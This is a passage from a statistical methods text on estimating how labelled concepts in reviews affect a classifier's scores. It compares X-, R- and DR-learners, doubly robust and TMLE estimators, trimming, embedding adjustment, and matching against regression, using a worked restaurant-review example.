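Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for treated and untreated groups of unequal size. It relies on effects following a simpler pattern than outputs do. For example, a classifier's score may depend on service, ambiance and noise in a complicated way, while praise for quiet adds roughly the same amount everywhere. A T-learner can't exploit this because it never models the effect directly. In one of their illustrations, the true effect is constant, and there are many untreated observations but only ten treated ones. The sensible model for the large group has a jump in it, while the sensible model for the ten treated points is a straight line. Subtracting one from the other produces a false jump in the estimated effect.

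For the change from unknown noise (value 0, common) to praise for quiet (value 1, rare), the X-learner works as follows:

1. Fit a separate outcome model for each value, as in the T-learner.
2. For each review with praise, subtract the unknown-noise model's prediction from the actual output. For each review with unknown noise, subtract the actual output from the praise model's prediction. The results are imputed individual effects.
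3. Regress the imputed effects on the covariates, separately in the two groups, which gives two estimates τ̂₁(z) and τ̂₀(z).
4. Combine them as τ̂(z) = g(z) τ̂₀(z) + (1 − g(z)) τ̂₁(z), typically with the propensity of praise as g.

When praise is rare, g is small and nearly all the weight goes to τ̂₁, which is estimated by comparing actual outputs for the rare reviews with predictions from the well-fitted model for the common ones. The poorly fitted model for the rare value has little influence on the result. Künzel and colleagues prove that if the effect is linear in the covariates, the error is of order m^(−a) + n^(−1), where n is the size of the rare group and m that of the common one, so the rare group needs only enough data to fit a simple effect.

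The X-learner helps only when the effect is simpler than the outputs. In the bad-service row of the running example, it subtracts 0.05 from the scores of the ten good-food reviews and gets an average effect of 0.35, the same as the T-learner. Only a second regression that shares information between rows could change this number. There is also less room for improvement with labelled concepts than with continuous covariates. An outcome model on a few labels is a finite table, so even the saturated model's error eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, and the learners differ in how many entries they have to estimate. If a concept has three values, the analyst has to run the procedure for each pair of values, and the effects from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive may no longer add up to the effect from negative to positive.

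### Partial pooling

An additive S-learner assumes that a concept has the same effect in every covariate group, while a T-learner allows the effects in different groups to be unrelated. Partial pooling is a compromise that allows each group its own effect but pulls these effects towards a common value, more strongly for groups with less data.

In the simplest version, the group effects are spread around a common mean with standard deviation ω, and each group's raw estimate τ̂_z has a standard error s_z. The pooled estimate is

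```
τ̃_z = w_z τ̂_z + (1 − w_z) τ̄,   with w_z = ω² / (ω² + s_z²)
```

where τ̄ is the estimated common mean. Suppose scores within each cell of the running example have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the food effect is then about 0.05 under bad service and 0.01 under good service. The results depend on how much variation in effects the model allows:

| Assumed spread of effects (ω) | Effect, bad service | Effect, good service | Average effect |
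|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Unlimited spread gives the T-learner's answer, and zero spread gives the additive S-learner's, with the same weights of 9.8 and 125. With only two groups, the data contain almost no information about ω, so the analyst has to assume a value. With dozens of covariate combinations, the analyst can estimate ω from the spread among the raw estimates, after subtracting the part that their standard errors explain.

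Penalised regressions can do the same if they penalise the average effect and its variation separately. Nie and Wager describe an earlier proposal that replaces the two lassos of a T-learner with a single one, which has one penalty for the covariates' general influence and another for their interactions with the treatment. It shrinks differences in effect directly, so it doesn't create them by shrinking two models unequally. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, build the idea into sums of trees:

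```
E[Y | z, c] = μ(z) + τ(z) × c
```

Here c is 0 or 1, μ describes how the output depends on the covariates at c = 0, and τ is the effect. μ and τ each have their own trees and their own amount of shrinkage, and τ shrinks towards a constant effect. The method also includes an estimate of the propensity among the predictors in μ to reduce regularisation-induced confounding. *Shrinkage Bayesian Causal Forests for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Estimation* (2021) explains that the method restrains τ more strongly than μ by default, on the belief that effects vary in simpler ways than outputs do. Künzel and colleagues suggest a smaller fix, an S-learner that shrinks towards the estimated average effect instead of zero.

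Pooling helps when effects in rare cells resemble those in common ones. The formula treats a rare cell's departure from the mean as random and unrelated to its rarity, which may not hold for a classifier. For example, reviews that combine good food with terrible service are rare, and the classifier may handle them unusually because it saw few like them in training. Pooling then pulls the estimate for those reviews towards the effect in ordinary ones, and ten reviews in the cell are too few to offset much of this pull.

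## Doubly robust estimators: adding a model of which concepts occur together

The additive S-learner's estimate of 0.63 comes from one bad prediction. It predicts a score of 0.67 for reviews with good food and bad service, but the ten such reviews average 0.40. A doubly robust estimator uses this kind of observed error to correct its estimate. The analyst fits a second model that predicts the concept label from the covariates, then uses the resulting propensities to estimate how much the outcome model's errors distort the average.

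The second model describes which concepts occur together in the texts. It does not depend on the explained model, so someone who compares five classifiers on the same labelled reviews can fit the propensities once and reuse them.

### Weighting the residuals

Inverse probability weighting uses propensities to estimate the effect without an outcome model. Under bad service, 2% of reviews have good food, so each of the ten good-food reviews counts as 1/0.02 = 50 reviews. Under good service the propensity is 0.50, so each good-food review counts as two. The weighted mean score for good food is (10 × 50 × 0.40 + 250 × 2 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.675, the same as the standardised mean. The same calculation gives 0.175 for bad food, so the estimated effect is 0.50.

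The augmented version, usually shortened to AIPW, starts from the outcome model's predictions and weights only the residuals. For a concept value c, with m̂ for the outcome model and p̂ for the estimated propensity, it is

```
θ̂_c = (1/n) Σᵢ { m̂_c(zᵢ) + 1[cᵢ = c] / p̂_c(zᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − m̂_c(zᵢ)) }
```

The average concept effect is θ̂_c′ − θ̂_c. A concept with three values needs three θ̂ estimates, one for each value, and the effects of successive changes still sum to the effect of the overall change.

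The first term inside the braces is ordinary standardisation. If the outcome model is wrong, the average of this term is off by the model's mean error over all inputs. We can observe that error only for inputs with concept value c, through the residual f(x) − m̂. Those inputs are not representative of the rest, and dividing by the propensity corrects for this. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) derives the same formula using a general method, which estimates the leading error of the simple estimator from the data and subtracts it.

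With the additive outcome model and the correct propensities of 0.02 and 0.50, the running example gives:

| | Outcome model alone | Correction | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, food set to good | 0.806 | −0.131 | 0.675 |
| Mean score, food set to bad | 0.178 | −0.003 | 0.175 |
| Food effect | 0.628 | −0.128 | 0.500 |

Nearly all of the correction comes from the ten reviews. Each has a residual of about −0.27 and a weight of 50, so together they lower the average over 1,000 reviews by 0.136.

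Now suppose the propensity model is wrong too, and assigns every review the overall share of good food, 0.26. All good-food reviews then have the same weight, and so do all bad-food reviews. Least squares with a food indicator makes the residuals sum to zero within each group, so both corrections are zero and the estimate stays at 0.63. A saturated outcome model would still give 0.50 whatever the weights, because its residuals average zero in every cell.

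### Why the errors multiply

Take all inputs with covariates z. A fraction p_c of them has concept value c, and their mean residual is m_c − m̂_c, where m_c is the true mean. The expected value of the expression in braces is therefore

```
m̂_c + (p_c / p̂_c) × (m_c − m̂_c)
```

and subtracting m_c leaves

```
error at z = (m̂_c − m_c) × (1 − p_c / p̂_c)
```

One factor is the outcome model's error and the other is the propensity model's relative error. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because the product is zero if either factor is zero. For the constant propensity of 0.26, the formula gives 0.273 × (1 − 0.02/0.26) = 0.252 under bad service and −0.011 × (1 − 0.50/0.26) = 0.010 under good service. Their average is 0.131, which equals the missing correction.

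The correction depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one, so small absolute errors matter a lot for rare combinations. If the propensity model gives 0.03 under bad service instead of 0.02, a third of the outcome error remains and the estimated effect is 0.55. If it gives 0.005, each of the ten reviews has a weight of 200, the correction overshoots, and the estimate falls to 0.09, which is far worse than the 0.63 from the additive model with no correction. Two slightly wrong models can therefore produce a worse estimate than one. Kang and Schafer made this danger well known with a simulation in 2007.

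The product matters most when both models are fitted with flexible regressions, whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. Kennedy bounds the remaining bias by the product of the two root-mean-square errors, divided by the smallest estimated propensity. If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4) and are around 0.1 with 10,000 texts, their product is around 0.01, about the size of sampling error. The outcome model alone could leave a bias of 0.1. If the product shrinks faster than sampling error, the analyst can also get a valid confidence interval from the spread of the expression in braces across inputs.

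Neither model helps against a confounder that nobody labelled. Both condition on the same covariates, and a missing one biases them together.

### Cross-fitting

The correction relies on honest residuals. A random forest can nearly reproduce the scores it was fitted to, which leaves residuals close to zero on those reviews. The correction is then close to zero as well, however poor the forest's predictions are for reviews it has not seen. Cross-fitting prevents this:

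1. Divide the inputs at random into folds, for example five.
2. For each fold, fit the outcome model and the propensity model to the other four.
3. Use these models to compute the expression in braces for the inputs in the fold left out.
4. Average over all inputs.

Each input's residual comes from a model fitted without that input, and all the data are used because each fold is held out in turn. Kennedy explains that without cross-fitting, the theory requires limits on the complexity of the fitted models, which may rule out the lasso and random forests.

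An additive model with nine parameters hardly overfits 1,755 texts, so cross-fitting has little benefit for labelled concepts. It also leaves less training data for rare cells. With five folds, each model is fitted to only about eight of the ten reviews with good food and bad service, and a cell with a single review has no training data when that review is held out. Okasa found in simulations that cross-fitting helps in large samples, but that using the full sample for everything is better in small ones.

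### Keeping the estimate within bounds

AIPW adds its correction at the end, so its estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. In the running example, a propensity of 0.003 instead of 0.02 would give an estimated mean score of −0.10 for good food. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) instead adjusts the outcome model's predictions and then averages them as usual. In one version, the analyst shifts all good-food predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale, choosing the shift so that the residuals, weighted by 1/p̂, sum to zero. With the correct propensities, this moves the predictions from 0.67 to about 0.48 under bad service and from 0.94 to about 0.87 under good service. Their average, 0.675, is correct, but neither figure is the true cell mean. TMLE targets the average effect and can leave individual cells wrong. It behaves like AIPW in large samples, and Kennedy cites the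 fact that it respects bounds as an argument for using it in smaller ones.

### The DR-learner

Averaging the corrected predictions gives one effect for all inputs. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, analyses a procedure that regresses them on the covariates instead, and calls it the DR-learner. *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* (2022) traces the idea to work by Mark van der Laan in 2005. For a change from bad to good food, with D = 1 for good food and p̂ for its propensity, the steps are:

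1. Divide the reviews into three parts. Fit the propensity model to one part and the two outcome models to another.
2. For every review in the remaining part, compute a pseudo-outcome:

```
φᵢ = m̂_good(zᵢ) − m̂_bad(zᵢ) + (Dᵢ − p̂(zᵢ)) / (p̂(zᵢ)(1 − p̂(zᵢ))) × (f(xᵢ) − m̂_cᵢ(zᵢ))
```

3. Regress φ on the covariates. The fitted values are the estimated effects.
4. Optionally, rotate the roles of the three parts and average the results.

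φ is nearly meaningless for a single review. Suppose we use the additive model and the correct propensities, and give every review its cell's mean score. Among the 500 reviews with bad service, φ is then −13.0 for each of the ten with good food and 0.62 for each of the 490 with bad food. An effect of −13.0 is impossible, because a probability can't change by more than 1. But the average of φ over all 500 reviews is 0.35, the correct effect for the bad-service row.

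Kennedy compares the procedure with an ideal one that is given both outputs for every input and regresses their difference on the covariates. Up to a constant factor, the DR-learner's squared error exceeds the ideal one's by at most the product of the squared errors of the two kinds of model. The T-learner and the X-learner have no such guarantee, since neither is doubly robust. In the simulation of Kennedy's that suits the method best, the effect is zero everywhere, but the outcome follows a jagged curve, and the propensity is 0.1 in one half of the data and 0.9 in the other. A T-learner smooths the curve differently in the two groups, so it estimates nonzero effects. The DR-learner cut the squared bias by a factor of about 100.

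A labelled concept leaves less room for this. If the final regression fits a separate value for each covariate setting, the DR-learner gives much the same cell differences as a saturated T-learner. It improves on them only when the final regression is simpler and the effects follow that simpler pattern.

### The R-learner

Nie and Wager take a different route to varying effects. Let h(z) be the mean output at covariates z, whatever the concept value, and p(z) the propensity of good food. An identity that the economist Peter Robinson used in 1988 relates the two leftovers:

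```
f(x) − h(z) = (D − p(z)) × τ(z) + error
```

A good-food review under bad service has 0.98 more good food than its covariates predict. Its score of 0.40 is 0.343 above the bad-service mean of 0.057, and 0.343 / 0.98 = 0.35. The R-learner turns this into a procedure:

1. Fit ĥ and p̂, each tuned to predict as well as possible, and obtain predictions for every input from models that did not see it.
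2. Choose the function τ that minimises the sum of squared differences between f(x) − ĥ(z) and (D − p̂(z)) × τ(z), plus a penalty on the complexity of τ.

The first step adjusts for confounding and the second estimates how the effect varies, so the analyst can use any regression method for τ and tune it by cross-validation on the same sum of squares. For one family of penalised regressions, Nie and Wager prove that errors in ĥ and p̂ have little effect on the estimate of τ as long as both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

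The R-learner's estimate of the average effect depends on how freely τ can vary. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) rewrites the sum of squares as a regression of the ratio (f − h) / (D − p) on the covariates, with weights (D − p)². If τ can differ between bad and good service, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.65, which average 0.50 over all reviews. If τ is constant, the estimate is the slope of one set of residuals on the other, as *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) notes, which is again 0.63. A heavy penalty on variation in τ moves the estimate from 0.50 towards 0.63. With three concept values and constant effects, the R-learner also has the contamination bias of the additive regression.

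With correct propensities, a wrong ĥ only adds noise to its estimates, but wrong propensities can bias them even when h is correct. In the example, using the correct h with a constant propensity of 0.26 lowers the estimated effects to 0.09 under bad service and 0.53 under good service. The same error would not have affected AIPW with a correct outcome model.

### When all the estimators agree

With a few labelled concepts, these methods can all give the same estimate. Suppose the outcome model is a table of cell means and the propensities are the observed shares, with no smoothing. Of the n_z inputs with covariates z, n_cz have concept value c, and their mean output is Ȳ_cz. Each method must estimate what the total output of all n_z inputs would be if they all had value c.

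- Saturated regression predicts Ȳ_cz for each of the n_z inputs, so the total is n_z × Ȳ_cz.
- Weighting gives each of the n_cz outputs a weight of n_z / n_cz, and the total is again n_z × Ȳ_cz.
- AIPW starts from the regression's total and adds weighted residuals, which sum to zero in every cell.
- Exact matching keeps the n_cz actual outputs and gives every other input the mean of its matches, Ȳ_cz. The total is n_cz × Ȳ_cz + (n_z − n_cz) × Ȳ_cz, which is the same number.

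Zeng, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference with high-dimensional discrete covariates*, prove the equality for regression, weighting and AIPW. The matching case follows from the line above, as long as the analyst averages over all matches in the cell. Drawing one match at random gives the same answer on average, but with more noise. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) contains the related result that, in randomised experiments, a regression with an indicator for every covariate group, interacted with the treatment, gives the same estimate as comparing means within groups.

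Some smoothed estimators also give identical estimates. Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2023), in *Covariate Balancing and the Equivalence of Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, study propensities chosen so that the weighted covariate means in each group equal those of the whole sample. The predictions of any linear outcome model then have the same average in each weighted group as in the whole sample. AIPW adds one of these averages and subtracts the other, so it gives the same estimate as weighting alone.

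A doubly robust estimate that matches a saturated regression does not independently confirm it, because the two are the same calculation. Double robustness becomes useful once the analyst smooths, for example by using an additive outcome model and a propensity model with more interactions, because the two models can then fail in different places.

### Ten reviews with a weight of 50

The equality also shows why double robustness does not solve the problem of sparse data. The 0.50 depends on the same ten reviews, each with a weight of 50, whichever method produces it. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.025, and the ten reviews account for nearly 90% of its variance.

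Smaller samples add a bias. Zeng and colleagues give an exact formula for this bias when empty cells are counted as zero. If the reviews came in samples of 100 with the same proportions, 37% of samples would contain no review with good food and bad service, and the estimated mean score for good food would be 0.07 too low on average.

Their general result concerns d covariate settings and n inputs. The worst-case squared error of these estimators is at most of order

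```
d²/n² + 1/n
```

so the number of texts has to grow faster than the number of settings. A food comparison that adjusts for three other concepts with three values each has 27 settings, few compared with 1,755 texts. Adjusting for seven makes 2,187, more than the number of texts. Even the smaller case isn't safe when a concept value is rare, because the d²/n² term carries a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)², where ε is the smallest propensity. At ε = 0.02 that factor is 2,401. Zeng and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on the order of the bound by more than a logarithmic factor without further assumptions. Fitting the two models on a separate sample breaks the equality but doesn't relax the requirement.

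Assuming that the concept has nearly the same effect in every setting relaxes this requirement. The analyst can then average over only the settings in which both concept values occur, and the error is of order d/n² + 1/n. For 2,187 settings and 1,755 texts, d/n² is about 0.0007, whereas d²/n² is about 1.6. The additive S-learner relies on this assumption, which is false in the running example.

### Trimming and overlap weights

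Another way to handle extreme weights is to leave out the inputs that cause them. A widely used rule by Richard Crump and colleagues, described in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), drops every input whose propensity is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the running example, this removes all 500 bad-service reviews. The estimate is then 0.65, with a small standard error, but it now measures the effect of food only when the service is good.

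Overlap weights do the same thing gradually. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) weights each unit by the probability that it would belong to the opposite group. Each of the ten good-food reviews with bad service gets a weight of 0.98 instead of 50, and each of the 490 bad-food ones gets 0.02. The good-food and bad-food groups then each contain 9.8 weighted reviews with bad service and 125 with good service, so service is balanced between them, and the estimated effect is 0.63.

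This is the same as the additive S-learner's coefficient. It is wrong as an estimate of the average concept effect, but correct for a population in which each service group is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p). Li and colleagues show that these weights give the smallest large-sample variance within a general class of weights that balance the groups.

Evidence from other fields favours addressing poor overlap, despite this drawback. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* reviews four decades of attempts to reproduce a job-training experiment's result from non-experimental data, and concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming is often more important than the choice of estimator. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) illustrates the tradeoff with a simulation in which, as overlap worsens, AIPW has wide and unstable intervals around the true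 effect, while its trimmed version moves steadily away from that effect. A sharp cutoff also makes the uncertainty harder to calculate, so *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) proposes a smooth approximation to the cutoff.

Trimming also makes effects harder to compare across concepts, because each concept has its own propensities and so keeps a different set of reviews. Over all 1,000 reviews, the average effect of food is 0.50 and that of service is 0.33. The same trimming rule applied to service removes the good-food reviews, 96% of which report good service, and leaves an effect of 0.25 among bad-food reviews. Food now seems 2.6 times as important as service instead of 1.5 times, although the classifier has not changed. A ranking of concepts therefore needs either one common population or a clear statement that each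 effect applies to a different one.

### Text embeddings as covariates

Labels record only part of a text. Adding an embedding, a list of numbers with which a neural network represents the whole text, can capture more of it, but the propensities then go to 0 or 1 because the text reveals the concept. Several recent methods try to keep the confounding information in a text while discarding whatever reveals the concept. The experiments below all use outcomes other than a model's prediction.

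Gui and Veitch call the overlap violation "apparent" because adjustment requires only the parts of the text that affect the outcome apart from the concept itself. The text's predicted outcomes with and without the concept can summarise those parts. Their procedure trains a language model with a separate output for each prediction, estimates the propensity from the two predictions alone, and uses these estimates in a cross-fitted doubly robust formula. The formula estimates the concept's direct effect among texts that have it.

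They tested it on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, which depended on the star rating, the product type and random noise. With strong confounding and low noise, the average error in estimating a true effect of 1.0 was 0.06, against 0.38 for the same outcome predictions without propensities. The simpler method was more accurate in one of the eight settings, which had weak confounding, low noise and no effect. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, compared with 2% or less for the simpler method. They also estimated how politeness in consumer complaints affected whether a company replied within 15 days. The unadjusted estimate was −0.04 and the doubly robust estimate was 0.20, but the outcome model alone gave 0.195.

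This argument is doubtful when the outcome is the prediction of the model being explained. It assumes that, once we know whether a review praises the food, the exact words of praise don't affect the outcome. But a classifier's score probably depends on whether the reviewer wrote "decent" or "sublime". An outcome model trained on the full text would learn this, so its two predictions would carry information about the food label, and overlap could fail again.

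*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) treats text only as a confounder. Zhang and Cai estimate the effect of intravenous fluids on a clinical outcome in patients at risk of sepsis, with clinical notes as covariates. In a simulation with one true confounder and good overlap, they replaced the confounder with many sparse, redundant text features. The estimated propensities clustered near 0 and 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 rose with the number of features. To address this, they select a small set of words such that the residuals of the treatment model and the outcome model are independent, and then apply AIPW. This can work because the patient's treatment isn't part of the note and the true confounder already had good overlap. With a concept effect, however, the full text determines the concept by definition, and the words to discard include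 those that express it.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to estimating concept effects. They strengthen a feature inside a language model as it generates text, then compare the texts in which the feature turned out strong with those in which it turned out weak. Raw embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to. They therefore predict each embedding dimension from the group, subtract the prediction, and pass the remainder to an R-learner. They prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the groups after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome depends on such differences.

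In their simulations, this reduced the error substantially, but they generated the simulated outcomes from the same residualised embeddings that the method adjusts for, which favours the method. The subtraction can also remove the confounding information. In the running example, suppose we subtract from each service label the average service label of reviews with the same food label, then regress the score on the food label and the result. The food coefficient is 0.79, the same as the raw difference without adjustment. Feldman and colleagues avoid the most severe form of this problem by dropping every base text that did not yield at least one steered text in each group, so both groups come from the same base texts. This isn't possible with naturally written reviews, because they don't come from shared base texts.

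Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes to learn the direction of a concept in a network's activations from pairs of texts that differ in little besides that concept. The method then estimates the effect of the position along that direction on outcomes such as readers' responses, using everything perpendicular to the direction as covariates. Sood states that this is an effect of the learned coordinate, which depends on the network and the pairs, and not a universal effect of the human concept. The proposal includes checks that can reject the separation of treatment from covariates, for instance when two halves of the pairs yield different directions.

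## Regression against matching: where the bias and the variance come from

Exact matching and a saturated regression give the same average concept effect if the analyst averages over all the matches in each cell. For a single text they can differ widely, because a match's score includes everything peculiar to the matched text, whereas a regression predicts the cell mean.

### The error for one text

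Take a review x with concept value c and covariates z, and let x′ be its counterfactual text with value c′. We can write each score as the mean of its cell plus a residual:

```
f(x)  = m(c, z)  + e
f(x′) = m(c′, z) + e′
```

The individual concept effect is then m(c′, z) − m(c, z) + e′ − e. The residuals e and e′ each have mean zero and variance s², and their correlation is r. The correlation is close to 1 if politeness adds the same amount to a review's score whatever the food was like, and close to 0 if politeness matters only in bad reviews.

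Matching subtracts f(x) from the mean score of K real reviews in the cell (c′, z). Regression can subtract f(x) from a prediction of the missing score, or it can predict both scores and subtract one prediction from the other. Suppose for now that the regression has the cell means exactly right, and let ū be the mean residual of the K matches. Subtracting the true effect from each estimate leaves these errors:

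```
K exact matches:                 ū − e′    variance s²(1 + 1/K)
Regression, missing side only:     − e′    variance s²
Regression, both sides:          e − e′    variance 2s²(1 − r)
```

With s = 0.2, the root-mean-square errors are:

| Estimator | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact match | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ten exact matches | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Regression, missing side only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
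| Regression, both sides | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Predicting both sides is better than using a single match whenever r is above zero, but r must exceed one half for it to be better than predicting one side.

In the benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, the matching baseline keeps the model's output for the original text and takes the missing output from one matched text, while the S-learner subtracts two predictions. A gap between their scores could therefore come from replacing the observed output with a prediction, or from estimating the missing output by regression instead of matching. Using regression only for the missing output is the closer counterpart to matching.

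Neither form of regression makes the best use of the text's own residual. The best linear guess of e′ is r × e, so the best prediction of the missing score is m(c′, z) + r × e, from which the analyst subtracts f(x). The error variance is then s²(1 − r²), which is never larger than under either form of regression. At r = 0.5, the error is 0.17. But r can't be estimated from ordinary labelled texts, because each one gives only one of the two residuals. To estimate it, the analyst needs some texts paired with their counterfactuals.

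The formulas assume that the matches' residuals are independent of one another and of e′, and that counterfactual texts resemble the real texts in their cell on average. The second assumption can fail if a confounder has no label or if edited reviews read differently from spontaneous ones. The formulas also assume that the reference is a single counterfactual text. If it were an average over many wordings, part of e′ would disappear for every method.

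Equal variances are the least realistic assumption, since a classifier's scores vary little in a cell whose mean is near 0 or 1. If the original cell has standard deviation s and the missing one s′, predicting both sides is better when r exceeds s / (2s′). For a change from a cell with standard deviation 0.05 to one with 0.20, that threshold is 0.125. For the reverse change, it is 2, and since r cannot exceed 1, predicting both sides is never better. The better formula can therefore depend on the direction of the change.

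Better matches can also lower the error. If the analyst picks a match whose residual has correlation ρ with e′, the variance for one match is 2s²(1 − ρ), and the match beats the cell mean when ρ exceeds one half. To find such matches, Gat and colleagues train a text encoder, aiming for matches that share the original's style as well as its labels. The training pulls each text towards versions of it that a language model has edited and towards texts with the same covariate labels, and pushes it away from texts in which the wrong concept has changed.

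### What a wrong outcome model costs

Real outcome models get cell means wrong. If b is the model's error in the original cell and b′ its error in the missing cell, the mean squared errors become

```
Missing side only:  s² + b′²
Both sides:         2s²(1 − r) + (b′ − b)²
```

An error that is the same in both cells cancels in the second formula but not in the first. However, an additive model's largest errors are usually confined to rare cells, so little of that error cancels.

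In the running example, the additive model predicts 0.67 for good food with bad service, but the ten reviews of that kind average 0.40. With s = 0.2, the model's error for the good-food version of a bad-service review is √(0.04 + 0.27²), or about 0.34. The error is 0.28 with one exact match and 0.21 with the average of all ten. In general, K exact matches have a lower error than a regression for the missing side when the regression's bias b′ is larger than s/√K, which is 0.20 for one match and 0.06 for ten.

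Cell means also have to be estimated. In a cell with n texts, a saturated regression has error variance s²(1 + 1/n), the same as matching to all n texts. With 22 texts, estimating the mean adds less than 5% to the variance, so an additive model can barely reduce it and may add bias. With one text, both the saturated model and the match have twice the error variance they would have if the cell mean were known, and borrowing from other cells can reduce the overall error if it adds a bias of no more than 0.2. The case for smoothing is therefore strongest in rare cells, where the additive form is also hardest to check.

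### Cell means make effects look too small

If τ is the difference between the two cell means, individual effects have a mean square of τ² + 2s²(1 − r). Predicting both sides gives τ for every text, so it leaves out the second term. For a weak concept with τ = 0.1, s = 0.2 and r = 0, the root mean square of the individual effects is 0.30. The regression gives an effect of 0.10 for every text, even though some would gain a lot and others would lose a lot.

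A single match adds the variation back. Its estimates have a mean square of τ² + 2s², or a typical size of 0.30, which matches the true typical size when r = 0. But the added variation comes partly from another text, so the estimate for any one review can be far off. At r = 0.8 the true typical size is only 0.16, and a single match still gives 0.30, nearly twice as large. Regression for the missing side gives 0.22 whatever r is, and averaging ten matches gives 0.23.

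Whether this matters in an evaluation depends on the distance measure. Abraham and colleagues and Gat and colleagues compare the estimated effect with the reference effect, both as lists with one number per class, using three measures:

- **L2 distance** is the ordinary length of the difference between the two lists. It penalises every kind of error and favours estimates near the centre of the possible answers, which are usually smaller than the effects themselves.
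- **Cosine distance** compares only direction. An estimate of (0.1, −0.1) for a true effect of (0.4, −0.4) gets a perfect score, so shrinkage costs nothing. When the estimate is close to zero, though, small errors can turn it in any direction.
- **Norm difference** compares only length. An estimate of (−0.4, 0.4) for the same effect gets a perfect score although it has the wrong sign for both classes.

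Norm difference is the measure most favourable to single matches, but the advantage is narrow. Suppose the output is one score, the residuals are normally distributed with s = 0.2 and r = 0, and the average effect is zero. One match and regression for both sides then have the same average L2 distance, 0.23. The average norm difference is 0.17 for one match and 0.23 for the regression, because the regression predicts no effect for anyone. With an average effect of 0.1, both have a norm difference of about 0.17. Regression for the missing side has an L2 distance of 0.16 with either average effect. Its norm difference can't be higher than that, because the lengths of two lists can't differ by more than the distance between them.

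### Average effects and the distance to a match

Residuals largely cancel in an average over many texts, so the number of matches per text matters less. In the running example, using one random match instead of the mean of all matches adds less than 4% to the variance of the average food effect, because most of that variance comes from the ten reviews with good food and bad service in both cases.

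A more serious problem arises when matches are inexact. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2006, split the error of a matching estimate into three parts. The first is sampling variation in which units are in the data, and the second is a weighted average of residuals. The third is a bias made up of terms like

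```
m(c′, zᵢ) − m(c′, zⱼ)
```

where j is the unit matched to i. The bias is zero if matches have identical covariates. Otherwise it depends on how far away the nearest match is.

With N units and k continuous covariates, a neighbourhood of radius h contains roughly N × hᵏ units, so the nearest unit is at a distance of order N^(−1/k). Halving that distance takes four times as many units with two covariates and 1,024 times as many with ten. Abadie and Imbens prove that the bias given the sampled covariates is at most of order N^(−1/k), and that the bias averaged over samples is in general no smaller than order N^(−2/k). Sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the bias is negligible in large samples with one covariate, but with five or more even N^(−2/k) shrinks more slowly than sampling error. The estimate still converges on the truth, but a confidence interval that ignores the bias can become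 increasingly misleading as N grows.

Matching also wastes some information because it uses a fixed number of neighbours however large the sample. Abadie and Imbens find that, with a single continuous covariate, the large-sample variance exceeds the lowest achievable variance by a fraction less than 1/(2M), where M is the number of matches. The excess is under 50% with one match and under 10% with five.

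Matching on concept labels avoids the slow convergence because the labels take only a few values. If overlap holds, every text has an exact match in a large enough sample, and Abadie and Imbens note that the number of discrete covariates doesn't affect the large-sample results. They add that in small samples, inexact matches on discrete covariates can produce the same biases as inexact matches on continuous ones. Matching on text embeddings with hundreds of dimensions is far more prone to bias. Texts probably vary along fewer dimensions than the embedding has, but even ten would be too many for a few thousand reviews. Requiring the labels to agree before matching on embeddings limits the bias to what comes from differences among texts with the same labels.

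### Correcting matches with a regression

The bias consists of differences between values of the outcome function, so a regression can estimate it. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, propose a correction that makes the matching estimate converge at the usual N^(−1/2) rate. The corrected prediction for text i is the average over its matches j of

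```
f(xⱼ) + m̂(c′, zᵢ) − m̂(c′, zⱼ)
```

The match supplies a real score, and the regression adjusts it for the difference in covariates. If the match is exact, the two predictions cancel and the regression has no influence. The formula can be rearranged as the regression's prediction for text i plus the residual of its match, which resembles the doubly robust estimators. The adjustment works well if the regression makes similar errors for a text and its match.

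Adding matches lowers the variance only until the cell runs out of exact matches, and after that it adds bias. Suppose an analyst requires 20 matches for the good-food version of a bad-service review, but only ten exact matches exist. The other ten have to come from reviews with good food and good service. The exact matches average 0.40 and the inexact ones 0.95, so the plain average is 0.675. The additive model estimates the service effect at 0.27, so correcting for service lowers the inexact matches to 0.68 and the overall average to 0.54. That is better than both the plain average and the additive model's 0.67, but still worse than the 0.40 from the exact matches alone.

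Abadie and Imbens tested the correction in a small simulation based on data from a job-training programme. A simple version did well compared with both plain matching and regression in terms of bias, root-mean-square error and confidence-interval coverage.

### An empty cell

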